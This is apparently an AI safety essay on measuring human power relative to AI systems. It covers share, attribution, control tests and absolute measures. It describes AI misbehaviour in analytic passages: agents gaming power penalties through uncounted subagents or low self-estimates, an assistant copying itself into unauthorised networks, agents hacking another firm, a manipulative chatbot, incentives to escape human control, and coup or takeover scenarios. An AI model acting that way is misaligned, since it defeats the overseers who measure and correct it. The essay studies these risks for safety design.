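The human share changes slowly as power grows, because bits are logarithmic. If the AI system in AI growth went from 40 to 50 bits, it could produce 1,024 times as many outcomes, but the human share would fall only from 50% to 44%. Measured in outcomes instead of bits, it would fall from 50% to 0.1%. Either unit is valid, but a designer who sets an alarm at a particular percentage has to choose one.

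### Bits that appear on both sides

The two values for AI-dependent power come from double counting. The people have 40 bits and the AI system has 34, but they share 30 of these, so there are only 44 different bits. Adding 40 and 34 to get 74 counts the shared bits twice, like adding a joint bank account to the wealth of both its holders. Dividing 40 by 74 gives 54%, which is therefore not a real share of the power.

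If the AI system alone gets credit for the shared bits, the human share is 10 out of 44, or 23%, as in common loss. If people alone get credit, it is 40 out of 44, or 91%, as at the start. The accounts are consistent either way, so one reasonable way to choose is to ask who decides how to use the shared bits when people and the AI system disagree. In AI-dependent power, the AI system decides, because it can stop helping and people have no replacement, so 23% is the better figure. If people could switch tomorrow to a provider that did not depend on any AI system, 91% would be closer.

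Crediting everything to the AI system also has a drawback, because every useful service that people accept but couldn't replace would lower the human share, even if it had run reliably for decades. Reporting both shares, 91% while the help lasts and 23% if it stops, shows how much power people have and how much of it depends on the AI system.

### Raising the share by disabling useful AI

The human share of power can work well as a warning but be dangerous as an objective. Suppose an AI system has 40 bits of its own and also gives each of the ten people a fifth bit. The human share is 56% if those ten extra bits count as the people's and 44% if they count as the AI system's. An agent maximising this share could disable most of the system, leaving it and each person with 4 bits. The human share would rise to 91%, but each person would lose half her outcomes.

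This is levelling down again, with the AI system as the better-off party. *IF-City* (2022), which applies an index from the same family as Theil's to city planning, lists lowering the average of better-off groups as one of three ways to reduce measured inequality. The human share of power is even easier to raise this way, because it reaches 100% whenever AI systems have no power, even if each person has only one bit.

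Subtracting a penalty from a score for human power keeps some protection against this. If $A$ is the number of bits that AI systems hold and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the score becomes

$$M = P - \lambda A,$$

where $P$ again covers only people. Disabling the AI system in the example lowers $P$ by 1 and $A$ by 36, or by 46 if the extra ten bits count as the AI system's. The agent would therefore still disable it if $\lambda$ were above about 0.02 or 0.03, depending on how the designer counts.

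The weight also determines which kinds of growth the agent chooses. Imagine that it can leave the ten people as they are or start a research programme that raises the AI system from 4 to 40 bits. The programme either gives people nothing, as in AI growth, or gives each of them one extra bit that she would keep without the AI system. If $M$ replaces $P$ in the long-term score and the agent follows the soft policy at $\beta_r = 5$, it starts the programme with these probabilities:

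| Weight of the penalty ($\lambda$) | Research gives people nothing | Research gives each person one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 90% |
| 0.028 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 6% |

A weight of 0.01 leaves a substantial chance of useless growth, and a weight of 0.05 prevents most of the useful research as well. The definition of power does not determine how many bits of AI-held power should count as much as one bit of human power.

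A weight that suits a small group may also be wrong for a large one. When every person gains one bit, $P$ rises by 1 however many people there are, but the AI system will often need more capability to help more people. If it needed 3.6 extra bits for each person it helped, the highest weight at which helping was worthwhile would fall from 0.028 for ten people to 0.000028 for ten thousand.

A designer could instead set a limit. Heitzig and Potham mention that their measure of long-term human power could serve as a constraint on an AI system that pursues some other aim, though they warn that there might be no available action that satisfies it. A minimum human share of 50% would require no exchange rate, and it would allow the growth in the table but forbid any further growth that did not also empower people. But if another company's AI system pushed the share below 50%, the agent could restore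 it only by empowering people or by weakening that system, and weakening it might be easier.

Both the penalty and the limit also require someone to measure $A$. In a model-based design, the optimising agent would probably estimate its own power from its world model, and an estimate that was too low would improve its score. Some outcomes would be hard for anyone else to check, such as those of research that only the AI system understands.

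### Penalising power over people

The human share and the penalty on $A$ both count AI-held power that has nothing to do with people. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise something narrower. They train teams of AI agents, and they measure the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the amount $i$ would lose if $j$ spent a single step doing whatever was worst for $i$:

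$$\text{power}(i, j) = V_i(\pi) - \min_{a_j} V_i(a_j, \pi_{-j}).$$

$V_i$ is the total reward $i$ can expect, $\pi$ is everyone's usual behaviour, and $a_j$ is $j$'s action for that one step. Each agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times the power others have over it.

In a small example, an agent can choose a safe move that always earns 2, or a risky move that earns 3 but lets another player reduce this to 0. After the penalty, the risky move is worth $3 - 3\lambda$, so the agent prefers the safe one once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

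Li and Dennis also prove that the penalised score with weight $\lambda$ equals the ordinary expected reward in a modified game, where with probability $\lambda$ an adversary takes control of another player for one randomly chosen step. In the small example, the risky move is worth $3(1-\lambda)$ in the modified game, the same as its penalised score. A designer can therefore choose $\lambda$ by estimating how likely another agent is to turn hostile or malfunction. Li and Dennis also use the modified game to prove that an equilibrium always exists, meaning a set of strategies in which every agent makes its own best trade-off between reward and exposure to the others.

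They tested two training methods on pairs of simulated cooks. The cooks make the most soup, nine portions, if one uses a shared pot nearby and the other uses a private pot further away. The second cook can then spoil the first one's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight portions and neither can interfere. One method occasionally makes a partner act as a saboteur during training, and the other subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the averages over five runs were:

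| Training | Reward | Power over the first cook | Power over the second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Occasional sabotage | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

With the penalty, the cooks gave up 10% of their reward and had about 60% less power over each other. In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 in this version, and the penalty reduced each cook's exposure from more than 100,000 points to less than 140. The cooks again gave up about a tenth of their reward. Occasional sabotage did not reliably reduce the exposure, because at a probability of 0.0001 the agents rarely met a saboteur during training.

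The experiments involved no people, and all agents shared a reward that the designers knew. A single hostile step is a mild test, because an AI system that turned against people could stay hostile for much longer. Each agent also limited the power that others had over it, while a safeguard for people would have to make an AI system limit its own power over them.

The idea applies to the five cases if a person's power replaces an agent's reward and the hostile behaviour lasts. In AI growth, the system has no power over people, so there is no penalty. In AI-dependent power, a refusal to help would lower $P$ from 0.68 to −2.32, so the penalised score is $0.68 - 3\lambda$. If people could have 3.5 bits each without any AI system, $P$ would be 0.18. The agent would prefer this option if $\lambda$ were greater than 1/6.

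Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar safeguard in an appendix. At each step, the agent assumes a small chance that it will become permanently corrupted and pursue the reverse of its objective, acting to reduce human power. This gives it a reason to avoid arrangements that a corrupted version of itself could use against people. As with Li and Dennis's weight, the designer has to choose a probability rather than an exchange rate between human and AI bits.

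Penalising power over people does not penalise harmless AI systems, and it requires no decision about who gets credit for shared bits. It also does not account for AI growth, which is acceptable only if relative disempowerment matters only because of conflict or domination. If people also lose something when they have less influence over civilisation as a whole, the designer still needs to measure the human share of power.

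### What counts as one AI system?

The Theil index gave 0.55 for one system with 40 bits and 0 for ten copies with the same total, so its result depends on how a designer divides AI systems into units. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines this division for legal purposes, because a penalty can't deter an AI system if it falls on a different one. In its opening story, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies work with AI systems from other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen.

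Arbel and colleagues answer by looking at goals. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly accept punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one.

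By this test, ten copies that share a goal are one agent with 40 bits, and ten copies with unrelated goals are ten agents with 4 bits each. The human share is 50% either way, which simplifies measurement but hides a difference in strength. Copies that share a goal can use all 40 bits to pursue it, while ten people with different goals usually can't. So people who hold half of all power could still lose most disputes with a united group of copies.

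Goals are hard to observe, however, and don't reliably match any convenient technical unit, such as a model, a running copy or a conversation. Arbel and colleagues propose letting the units form by themselves. People would own companies that AI systems run, and these companies would hold the money and computing power the systems need. An AI manager that shared control with a system with other goals would risk losing those resources, and badly organised companies would eventually run out of them. Over time, each company should come to behave like a single agent.

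Such companies would give designers something to count and a register to count it from. But this is still a proposal, and the argument for it works only if AI systems can't easily get resources elsewhere and if competition removes the badly organised companies before they do much harm.

### Power in a system that nobody counts

A penalty on the optimising agent's own power gives the agent a reason to put power somewhere else. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong studied penalties that limit how much an AI system can increase its ability to achieve certain outcomes. He showed that a system could avoid some of these penalties by building another machine, which he called a subagent.

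In his example, a robot's goal is to reach a blue button, but it incurs a penalty if it becomes better able to press a red one. The short route passes close to the red button, so the robot would have to take a long detour to avoid the penalty. Instead, it builds a second robot and sends that one along the short route. The penalty depends only on how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved.

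This works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could order the second robot to press the red button, its own ability to get the button pressed would rise and the penalty would apply. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to create machines that it doesn't fully control, and people may not control them either. Armstrong found that subagents undermine penalties for gaining power but not penalties for losing it. He traced the problem to a more general weakness in penalties based on what an agent could do later. The agent can avoid them by restricting its own later choices.

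In the running example, an optimising agent could keep its own 4 bits and build a second system with 36. The human share would stay at 91% if the designer counted only the agent, but would be 50% if the designer counted both systems. Counting every AI system seems to solve this, but it requires a way to recognise one. Armstrong compares a subagent with a boulder that rolls past the red button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and the subagent can't because of its programming. It is hard to say why only one of them had the power to press it.

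Someone suggested adding a reward that penalizes creating a subagent. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this would require a general definition of a subagent, a problem he considers unsolved and suspects is unsolvable. He added that the penalty for creating a subagent must also be larger than the penalty for not creating one.

A penalty could also count too much power, as a reader noted in a comment on the original post. If it covered any increase in power in the agent's surroundings, it would include increases in human power, and the agent would have a reason to keep people from becoming more capable. The measure must therefore distinguish people from machines, even if it never divides the machines into separate agents.

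How AI systems are divided up matters less for the human share, which requires only their total power, but that total must include every system. A human share calculated from a list of known AI systems is an upper limit, because the true share is lower if the list leaves out any independent power.

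## Does it help to credit AI-held power to the people behind the systems?

Many AI systems follow someone's instructions, so some of the power that looks AI-held may belong to a person. Attribution means counting an AI system's power as that of its principal, the person or body it acts for. Like the human share, it requires a list of AI systems and an estimate of each one's power. For each system, the designer then identifies who can direct it, who can correct its behavior, and who can stop it. If one person can do all three, the designer adds the system's bits to that person's. If nobody can, the designer records the bits separately as unattributed power.

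These abilities give people different numbers of bits. Someone who can make a system produce any of its $2^{40}$ possible combinations of outcomes gains 40 bits. Someone who can only stop the system or let it run gains 1 bit. A person might also choose one of 1,024 broad results and leave the details to the system, perhaps because she couldn't understand them. She would gain 10 bits, and the other 30 would stay with the system.

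### One owner under the Gini coefficient and P

In One owner, one of the ten people fully directs a system with 40 bits. Attribution raises her power from 4 bits to 44, while the other nine people keep 4 each. The Gini coefficient is then

$$G = \frac{9 \times 40}{10 \times 80} = 0.45,$$

compared with 0 when the designer leaves the AI system out. If she already directed the system when it had only 4 bits, the coefficient was 0.08 at the start.

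Attribution can also show that an apparently common loss is a concentration of power in one person. Judged by their own scores, ten people who have each fallen from 4 bits to 1 look equally disempowered. If one of them directs the AI system and its 34 bits, she has 35 bits, and the coefficient is 0.70.

The aggregate score $P$ moves the other way. In One owner, the sum behind $P$ is 10/16 without attribution. Attribution shrinks the owner's term from 1/16 to almost nothing, so the sum falls to 9/16 and $P$ rises from 0.68 to 0.83. $P$ rises whenever anyone gains power and nobody else loses any. Suppose an agent that maximises $P$ over the long term can either leave the ten people as they are or permanently give one of them a 40-bit system. Under the soft policy at $\beta_r = 5$, it would choose to give the system 63% of the time.

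$P$ favours sharing when sharing is possible. If each of the ten people directed 4 of the system's 40 bits, $P$ would be 4.68. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to split a resource equally between two people unless power rises very steeply with the amount each person receives. But if the owner refuses to share, the agent still has a reason under $P$ to make her more powerful, and no reason to hold her back unless it predicts that she will harm the others. Attribution therefore needs a relative measure alongside $P$ to show how concentrated power is.

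### Ownership, benefits and control

A designer could credit an AI system's power to its legal owner, the people who benefit from it or whoever controls it, and these can all be different people. Suppose one of the ten people is a trustee who directs the system but has to pay everything it earns to the other nine. Crediting the nine beneficiaries gives each 4.44 extra bits and results in a Gini coefficient of 0.05, while crediting the trustee results in a coefficient of 0.45.

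The benefits test also risks counting the same power twice. If the payments let someone attain more goals, her own score has already risen. She doesn't gain the system's power as well, because she can't tell it what to do.

Legal ownership is easier to check, but companies can own other companies, and the person at the end of the chain may be hard to find. Money-laundering investigators have the same problem when they look for the beneficial owner, which the Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* describes as the ultimate natural person exercising influence over a legal entity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), an anti-money-laundering law, has detailed rules for finding this person.

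Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that EU law uses two tests to identify a company's beneficial owners. A person meets the ownership test by holding at least 25% of the company's shares, votes or rights to profits, and the control test by being able to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. Investigators have to apply both tests in parallel, even if the ownership test has already identified someone.

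The ownership test is calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain of companies and adding up the results, as the law firm William Fry explains. Suppose a woman owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of the company running an AI system. Her stake in the last company is $0.51^3$, or about 13%, so she fails the ownership test. But her majority at every level lets her decide what the last company does, so she passes the control test. Dividing the system's 40 bits in proportion to ownership would give her about 5 bits, although she can direct all 40.

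The rules were written to identify people, so they are less useful for deciding how much power to credit to each person. Four people with 25% each would all be beneficial owners, and crediting each of them with the whole system would count its 40 bits as 160. Five people with 20% each would all fail the ownership test, even though together they own the whole company. For a trust, the law lists both the trustees and the beneficiaries, but a measure of power has to distinguish between them.

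Control of an AI system can change faster than a register is updated. Companies have up to 28 days to report a change of beneficial owner, but a developer could retrain a system to obey someone else much sooner. Legal ownership also gives people control only as long as institutions enforce it. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode as people lose economic and political leverage. An owner might then keep her legal title to an AI system but have no way to make it obey.

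### A formal test of control

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define effective control for the simplest instruction, an order to shut down. In their model, an AI system acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the system decides whether to comply. The result has value $U$ for the person, where 0 is neutral. They list three conditions for effective control.

| Condition | Meaning | Formula |
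|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The system shuts down if she asks | $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$ |
| Vigilance | She asks whenever she should, given what she knows | if $\mathbb{E}[U \mid o] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid o]$, then $H=0$ |
| Caution | Shutting down would not leave her below the neutral level | $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$ |

Here $H=0$ is her request, $S=0$ is the shutdown, $o$ is what she has observed and $U_{S=0}$ is the value she would get if the system shut down. The "do" in the first formula means that the system must comply even if the request comes in a situation where she normally wouldn't make it. A system that has never disobeyed because nobody has asked it to stop might still fail this condition.

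Carey and Everitt also study what happens if the person changes her mind. Following the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, they call a system non-obstructive if, after the change, she can expect to do at least as well with it as she would if it shut down. They prove that a system is non-obstructive for every change of mind that leaves her vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

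The proof doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive system can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The people in AI-dependent power might have a stop button that always works, but pressing it would reduce each person's power by 3 bits, which is more than they can accept losing. Caution would rule this out if the designer set the neutral level at the 4 bits each person has now.

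Vigilance can fail even when an operator has every legal right to stop its system. Suppose a company gives its AI agents a routine task, and they go beyond it by breaking into another firm's computers. The company ran the agents throughout, but it couldn't order them to stop because it learned of the attack only after it had ended. A register would list the company as the party in control, although nobody there was directing what the agents did.

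Control in this sense depends on the person as well as the system. An engineer who understands a system's plans might know when to stop it, while the company's owner might not. The owner could still have control through the engineer if the engineer reliably reports problems and follows the owner's orders. A designer therefore has to apply the test to each possible principal, taking into account the people that principal relies on.

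Passing the test shows only that someone can stop the system, which counts as 1 bit in the accounts, however powerful the system is. Carey and Everitt think solving the shutdown problem is probably key to handling other instructions, but crediting a person with all 40 bits would require evidence that the system also follows her other instructions.

The conditions are also hard to check. Checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the person, which designers of power measures hoped to avoid. A designer could replace $U$ with the person's power score, but the result would have all the faults of that score. Checking obedience doesn't require judging the person's interests, but it does require a definition of shutdown, which has to include stopping any other AI systems that the system has passed its work to.

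### Shared, overruled and conditional control

Suppose ten customers each direct their own 4-bit copy of an AI system, which brings each customer's total to 8 bits and gives a Gini coefficient of 0. If they instead voted on everything a single 40-bit system does, the designer could again add 4 bits to each person's score. The coefficient would still be 0, but nobody could choose any of the system's outcomes alone. If six of the ten always voted together, they would control the system completely, and dividing its bits among those six would give a coefficient of 0.20. Scoring the voters as a group, as Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote, would describe their power more accurately but wouldn't determine each person's share.

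More than one party can also control the same AI system. One company may give the system its daily instructions while the developer can retrain it or change its rules. If their instructions conflict, the developer prevails, so the designer should credit the developer with whatever power it could redirect. It is still useful to record how much the operating company can do while the developer doesn't intervene. If the developer could only cut off access, it would have the power to stop the system, but most of the bits would be credited to the operating company.

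Sometimes the person who can overrule the others is hidden. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional company whose chief executive has its AI systems secretly trained to serve him. The government later creates a committee to oversee the systems and takes away his special access. The committee votes, but the systems still serve him and influence the other members. If the committee had ten members who each started with 4 bits and officially shared control of a 40-bit system equally, the official arrangement would give a coefficient of 0, but the actual arrangement would be One owner, with a coefficient of 0.45.

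An AI system that obeys only when it agrees is under nobody's control. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a chatbot that manipulates its user's requests and then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot still shuts down whenever that is better for her, because it has worked out what she values. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, her expected value would be −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot shut down.

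A less strange system might carry out every instruction it approves of and ignore the rest. Its record would be the same as an obedient system's until someone gave it an instruction it disliked. The designer shouldn't credit its power to the user, because she could lose its help by changing her mind about what she wants. Her score already includes whatever the system is expected to do for her.

If nobody can stop or redirect an AI system, its power belongs in the unattributed entry. Similarly, under the EU rules, banks and other regulated businesses that can't find a company's beneficial owner must record that they found none. They also identify the company's senior managers, but this doesn't make the managers owners. A designer could likewise name someone responsible for an AI system without crediting that person with its power.

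### How attribution can hide the loss

Attribution does the most harm when it credits people with power they don't have. This could easily happen, because most AI systems have a legal owner, and a government might claim to hold a public system on behalf of everyone. The table gives $P$ for two of the running cases when nobody controls the AI system.

| Who gets credit for the AI system's power | Start | Common loss | AI growth |
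|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.68 | −2.32 | 0.68 |
| Its nominal owner, one of the ten | 0.82 | −2.17 | 0.83 |
| All ten people equally | 1.08 | 1.08 | 4.68 |

Equal credit hides common loss completely. The ten people and the AI system together hold 44 bits before and after the loss, so each person's credited share is 4.4 bits both times. In the accounts, the Gini coefficient stays at 0 and total human power stays at 44 bits, even though each person has gone from 16 possible outcomes to two. AI growth looks even better than common loss under equal credit, because each person's credited share is 8 bits when she still has 4.

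In common loss, crediting the nominal owner also keeps the total at 44. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.08 to 0.70, which shows that something is wrong but could lead to the wrong remedy. A government might respond by forcing the owner to sell her shares or divide them among the ten people, which would lower the coefficient without giving anyone control of the AI system.

Either mistake also raises the human share to 100%, because it leaves no AI-held power in the accounts. Power that isn't credited to people has to stay on the AI side. Power should also be counted there by default when nobody has good evidence that people control it, because otherwise every gap in the evidence would make people look more powerful.

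Even accurate attribution can create a bad incentive if an agent acts to lower the Gini coefficient of human power. While one person controls the 40-bit system, the coefficient is 0.45. If the system escapes her control, its power moves to the unattributed entry and the coefficient falls to 0. The agent would therefore have a reason to help AI systems, including itself, escape human control. To remove this incentive, the objective would have to treat unattributed power as at least as bad as the same power in one person's hands. An agent that acts to raise $P$ would have the opposite incentive, though a weak one, because the escape would lower $P$ from 0.83 to 0.68.

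### Are people or AI systems more likely to end up with the power?

Crediting AI-held power to people is most useful if people keep control of AI systems and a few people gain most of the power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Hadshar explains in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that this might become easier. Seizing a state has usually required many people's help, but a small group with a large AI workforce might need nobody else. Military AI systems could obey one official instead of the law, have secret loyalties or be hacked.

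Wealth could have a similar effect without a coup if governments came to rely on AI companies for most of their revenue. But Hadshar acknowledges that power might stay widely distributed. AI research might not speed itself up enough to give one developer a lasting lead, regulation might work, and almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power.

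One reason to expect people to lose power to AI systems is that they may not be able to keep those systems loyal. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, but the project notes that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that people attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems with the task and would struggle to use other people to keep those systems in check. Their attempt could make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose power without anyone seizing it, as institutions stop needing them.

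The available estimates don't show whether people or AI systems are more likely to take power. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator if AI systems don't take over first. This outcome would be more likely than an AI takeover only if the chance of an AI takeover were below about 17% at the upper estimate, or about 2% at the lower one. The range also leaves out groups that seize power together, which would raise the chance that people take power, and a gradual loss of power to AI systems, which would raise the chance that AI systems end up with it.

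80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as its most pressing problem, ahead of extreme power concentration. The ranking takes into account how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be and how much people can do about it. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* considers only how bad the outcomes would be. A takeover by people could be worse even if it were less likely, so likelihood and severity have to be estimated separately.

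The two outcomes may also be impossible to tell apart while they are happening. The AI Futures Project notes that a chief executive using loyal AI systems to take power would look much the same from outside as AI systems using him and planning to turn on him later. If the systems are loyal, the accounts should show One owner, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 and no unattributed power. If they aren't, the coefficient should be 0, with 40 unattributed bits. A designer who can't tell which is happening should report both results, because their average, a coefficient of 0.225 with 20 unattributed bits, would be wrong in either case.

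## What do absolute measures of human power add?

The Gini coefficient, the Theil index and the human share all compare one holder's power with another's, so all three can improve while people lose power. A designer can guard against this by adding an absolute term, which depends on how much power people have. Moral philosophers have debated the same fault in equality as a goal for decades, and each of their main replies suggests a different absolute term.

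### The levelling-down objection and the replies

The objection applies to the belief that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If so, removing an inequality must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Parfit's example is that, on this belief, it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even though this would help nobody. Egalitarians can agree that doing so would be wrong, because they also value other things, but critics object that nothing about it would be good.

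In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the objection to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody in any respect. He rejects the Slogan because it conflicts with every impersonal ideal, such as the idea that people should fare in proportion to what they deserve. The Slogan also has trouble with choices that determine who will exist. Suppose people keep their power for life, but each generation is born with less than the one before, until everyone has 1 bit instead of 4. No individual has lost anything, and the people with 1 bit might never have existed if history had gone differently. An absolute measure would still show the fall, because it compares populations at different dates.

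The Slogan also matters for AI growth, where no person has fewer options than before. Anyone who endorses the Slogan must either accept the growth or find some respect in which it makes a person worse off, such as by exposing them to a system that could turn hostile.

One reply to the objection is to give priority to the worse off instead of aiming for equality. On Parfit's Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is just as hard whether or not other people live lower down. On this view, if the better-off lose something and nobody gains, the result is simply a loss. PhilPapers' *Priority and Prioritarianism* notes that philosophers dispute whether the view avoids the objection. Temkin, for example, reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that the Priority View is as impersonal as egalitarianism, so anyone who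 rejects equality because of the Slogan should reject priority too.

Sufficientarians care about whether people have enough. According to Timmer (2021), some also hold that no distributive principle applies once people have enough, while the others hold only that the principles change at that point.

Pluralists value equality alongside other things. Parfit asks us to compare a population in which everyone is at level 150 with unequal ones. Most pluralists would prefer half at 199 and half at 200, because the gain is large and the inequality is tiny. They would reject half at 101 and half at 200. If half were at 200 and the rest somewhere between 120 and 150, he thinks they might find the choice hard, because no principle fixes the relative importance of equality and benefits.

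### Turning the replies into measures

A priority measure is a sum in which each further bit of a person's power adds less than the one before. Examples are the sum of square roots and Heitzig and Potham's $P$. A sufficiency measure sets a floor of $m$ bits for every person and adds up the shortfalls below it. Counting the people below the floor would be simpler, but an agent that minimised this count could abandon the weakest person to help someone just below the floor.

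The economist Amartya Sen combined the average with equality in a single formula. Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen’s Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare*, trace its first appearance to Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*. For power instead of income, it is

$$W = \bar{w}\,(1 - G) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2n - 2k + 1)\, w_k,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is average power, $G$ is the Gini coefficient and $w_k$ is the power of the $k$-th weakest person. With three people, the weakest has a weight of 5/9, the middle person 3/9 and the strongest 1/9. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives a simple interpretation. Draw a person at random twice, allowing the same person both times, and record the lower of the two values. The average result is Sen's measure.

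Every weight in the sum is positive, so $W$ rises whenever anyone gains and nobody loses, and levelling down always lowers it. Stark and Budzinski call the first result surprising, because a gain for the richest person also raises the Gini coefficient. The table shows the three measures for the three people from the first section, with a floor of 2 bits.

| Power of the three people (bits) | Sum of square roots | Total shortfall below 2 bits | Sen's measure |
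|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 (starting point) | 6.00 | 1 | 2.89 |
| 4, 4, 6 (strongest gives 3 bits to weakest) | 6.45 | 0 | 4.22 |
| 0, 1, 16 (concentration) | 5.00 | 3 | 2.11 |
| 1, 1, 1 (levelling down) | 3.00 | 3 | 1.00 |

Levelling down is a loss on all three measures, but how it compares with concentration depends on the measure. The shortfalls in the last two rows are equal because the strongest person's 16 bits don't count above the floor.

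Sen's measure also gives an exact answer to Parfit's hard case. If half the people are at 200, it ranks that outcome below one with everyone at 150, unless the other half are above 133.3. A designer who chooses this formula also chooses how much equality is worth.

### What the measures show in the five cases

The ten people remain equal in all five cases, as long as the designer doesn't credit anyone with the AI system's power. The Gini coefficient is then 0, so Sen's measure equals each person's power. It falls from 4 at the start to 1 in "common loss", and stays at 4 in "AI growth", "AI-dependent power" and "one owner and many copies".

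The other two measures also change only in common loss, where the sum of square roots falls and the total shortfall rises from 0 to 10 bits. But if the designer had set the floor at 1 bit, common loss would have met it and the shortfall would have stayed at 0.

Crediting the owner with the AI system's power doesn't help either. In One owner, average power would then be 8 bits and the Gini coefficient 0.45, so Sen's measure would rise from 4 to 4.4. The strongest of ten people has a weight of only 1/100, but a gain of 40 bits still adds 0.4. Priority measures also rise when only the strongest person gains. Temkin points out that the Priority View approves of vast gains for the best-off if these don't come at the expense of the worse-off.

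Absolute measures therefore detect a fall in everyone's power but none of the other changes, as long as the designer scores people's power under the AI system's expected behaviour.

### Scoring people without the AI system's help

A designer can recalculate the person's score with the same formula, but assume that the AI system does nothing or works against her instead of following its actual policy.

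For the resident who relies on the transport system, a stoppage lowers her score from 4 bits to 1. If the system took passengers to random destinations, her score would be about 1.05 bits, hardly more than if it had stopped.

A definition of hostility needs to specify whether the AI system can observe a person before acting against her. Suppose the system with gates on 14 of a resident's 16 paths can close only one gate at a time. If it has to choose the gate in advance, she loses one destination and has 3.91 bits of power. If it can watch where she is going and close the gate in front of her, she can count on only the two destinations whose paths have no gates, and has 1 bit. A designer who assumed that the system had to choose in advance would greatly overestimate her power if it could watch her.

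The table gives each person's score under all three conditions. The row with gates assumes an observant system.

| Case | AI behaves as expected | AI stops | AI turns against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Common loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI growth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI growth with gates | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AI-dependent power | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ten people are equal, so these figures are also the values of Sen's measure. With the AI system stopped, AI-dependent power looks the same as common loss, and a floor of 2 bits would detect both. Only the test with a hostile system can detect the gates, because they stay open if the system merely stops.

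The row for common loss assumes that people recover nothing when the AI system stops. If the system had bought up their land, shutting it down might let them take the land back, which would raise their score. A designer who tested people only with the system stopped could then miss the loss they suffer while it runs, so the lowest of the three scores is the safest to compare with a floor.

### Planning for a breakdown

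Heitzig and Potham don't report separate scores of this kind. In an appendix to the 2026 version, they build the possibility of failure into the optimising agent's world model. Their first hedge is a probability $\delta$, at each step, that the agent becomes defunct and does nothing from then on, either temporarily or permanently. They require

$$\delta > 1 - \gamma_r,$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the agent's discount factor. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the probability must be above 1% per step. If it is exactly 1% and breakdowns are permanent, about half of the discounted future comes after a breakdown. The agent then has to give roughly as much weight to life without its help as to life with it.

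This would change the agent's decision about reorganising the ten people's town. Reorganising it would give each person 5 bits instead of 4, but only 1 bit if the agent stopped helping. The sum behind $P$ is 0.625 if the agent leaves the town alone. After the reorganisation, the sum is 0.31 while the agent works and 5 once it breaks down. With $\eta = \rho = 1$ and a 1% chance of permanent breakdown per step, the discounted average after reorganising is about 2.6. This is higher than 0.625, so the agent would leave the town alone, as it would whenever the chance of breakdown per step is above about 1 in 1,400.

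The hedge depends on the agent's own forecast, so it can fail if the forecast is wrong. An agent that overestimated how quickly people could replace it would consider the reorganisation safer than it is. Separate scores depend on the same sort of forecast, but an outside reviewer can at least see the figure of 1 bit and challenge it.

### Planning for a hostile agent

The second hedge covers the possibility that the agent becomes corrupted and works against the objective. Heitzig and Potham add a marker to the world model that records whether this has happened, and a small probability $\delta'$ that it happens at each step. Once it has happened, they multiply $P$ by −1, so the corrupted agent prefers people to have less power. When the uncorrupted agent looks ahead to such a future, they also multiply the long-term score $L$ by −1, so that it favours human power again. The method requires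 $\rho = 1$.

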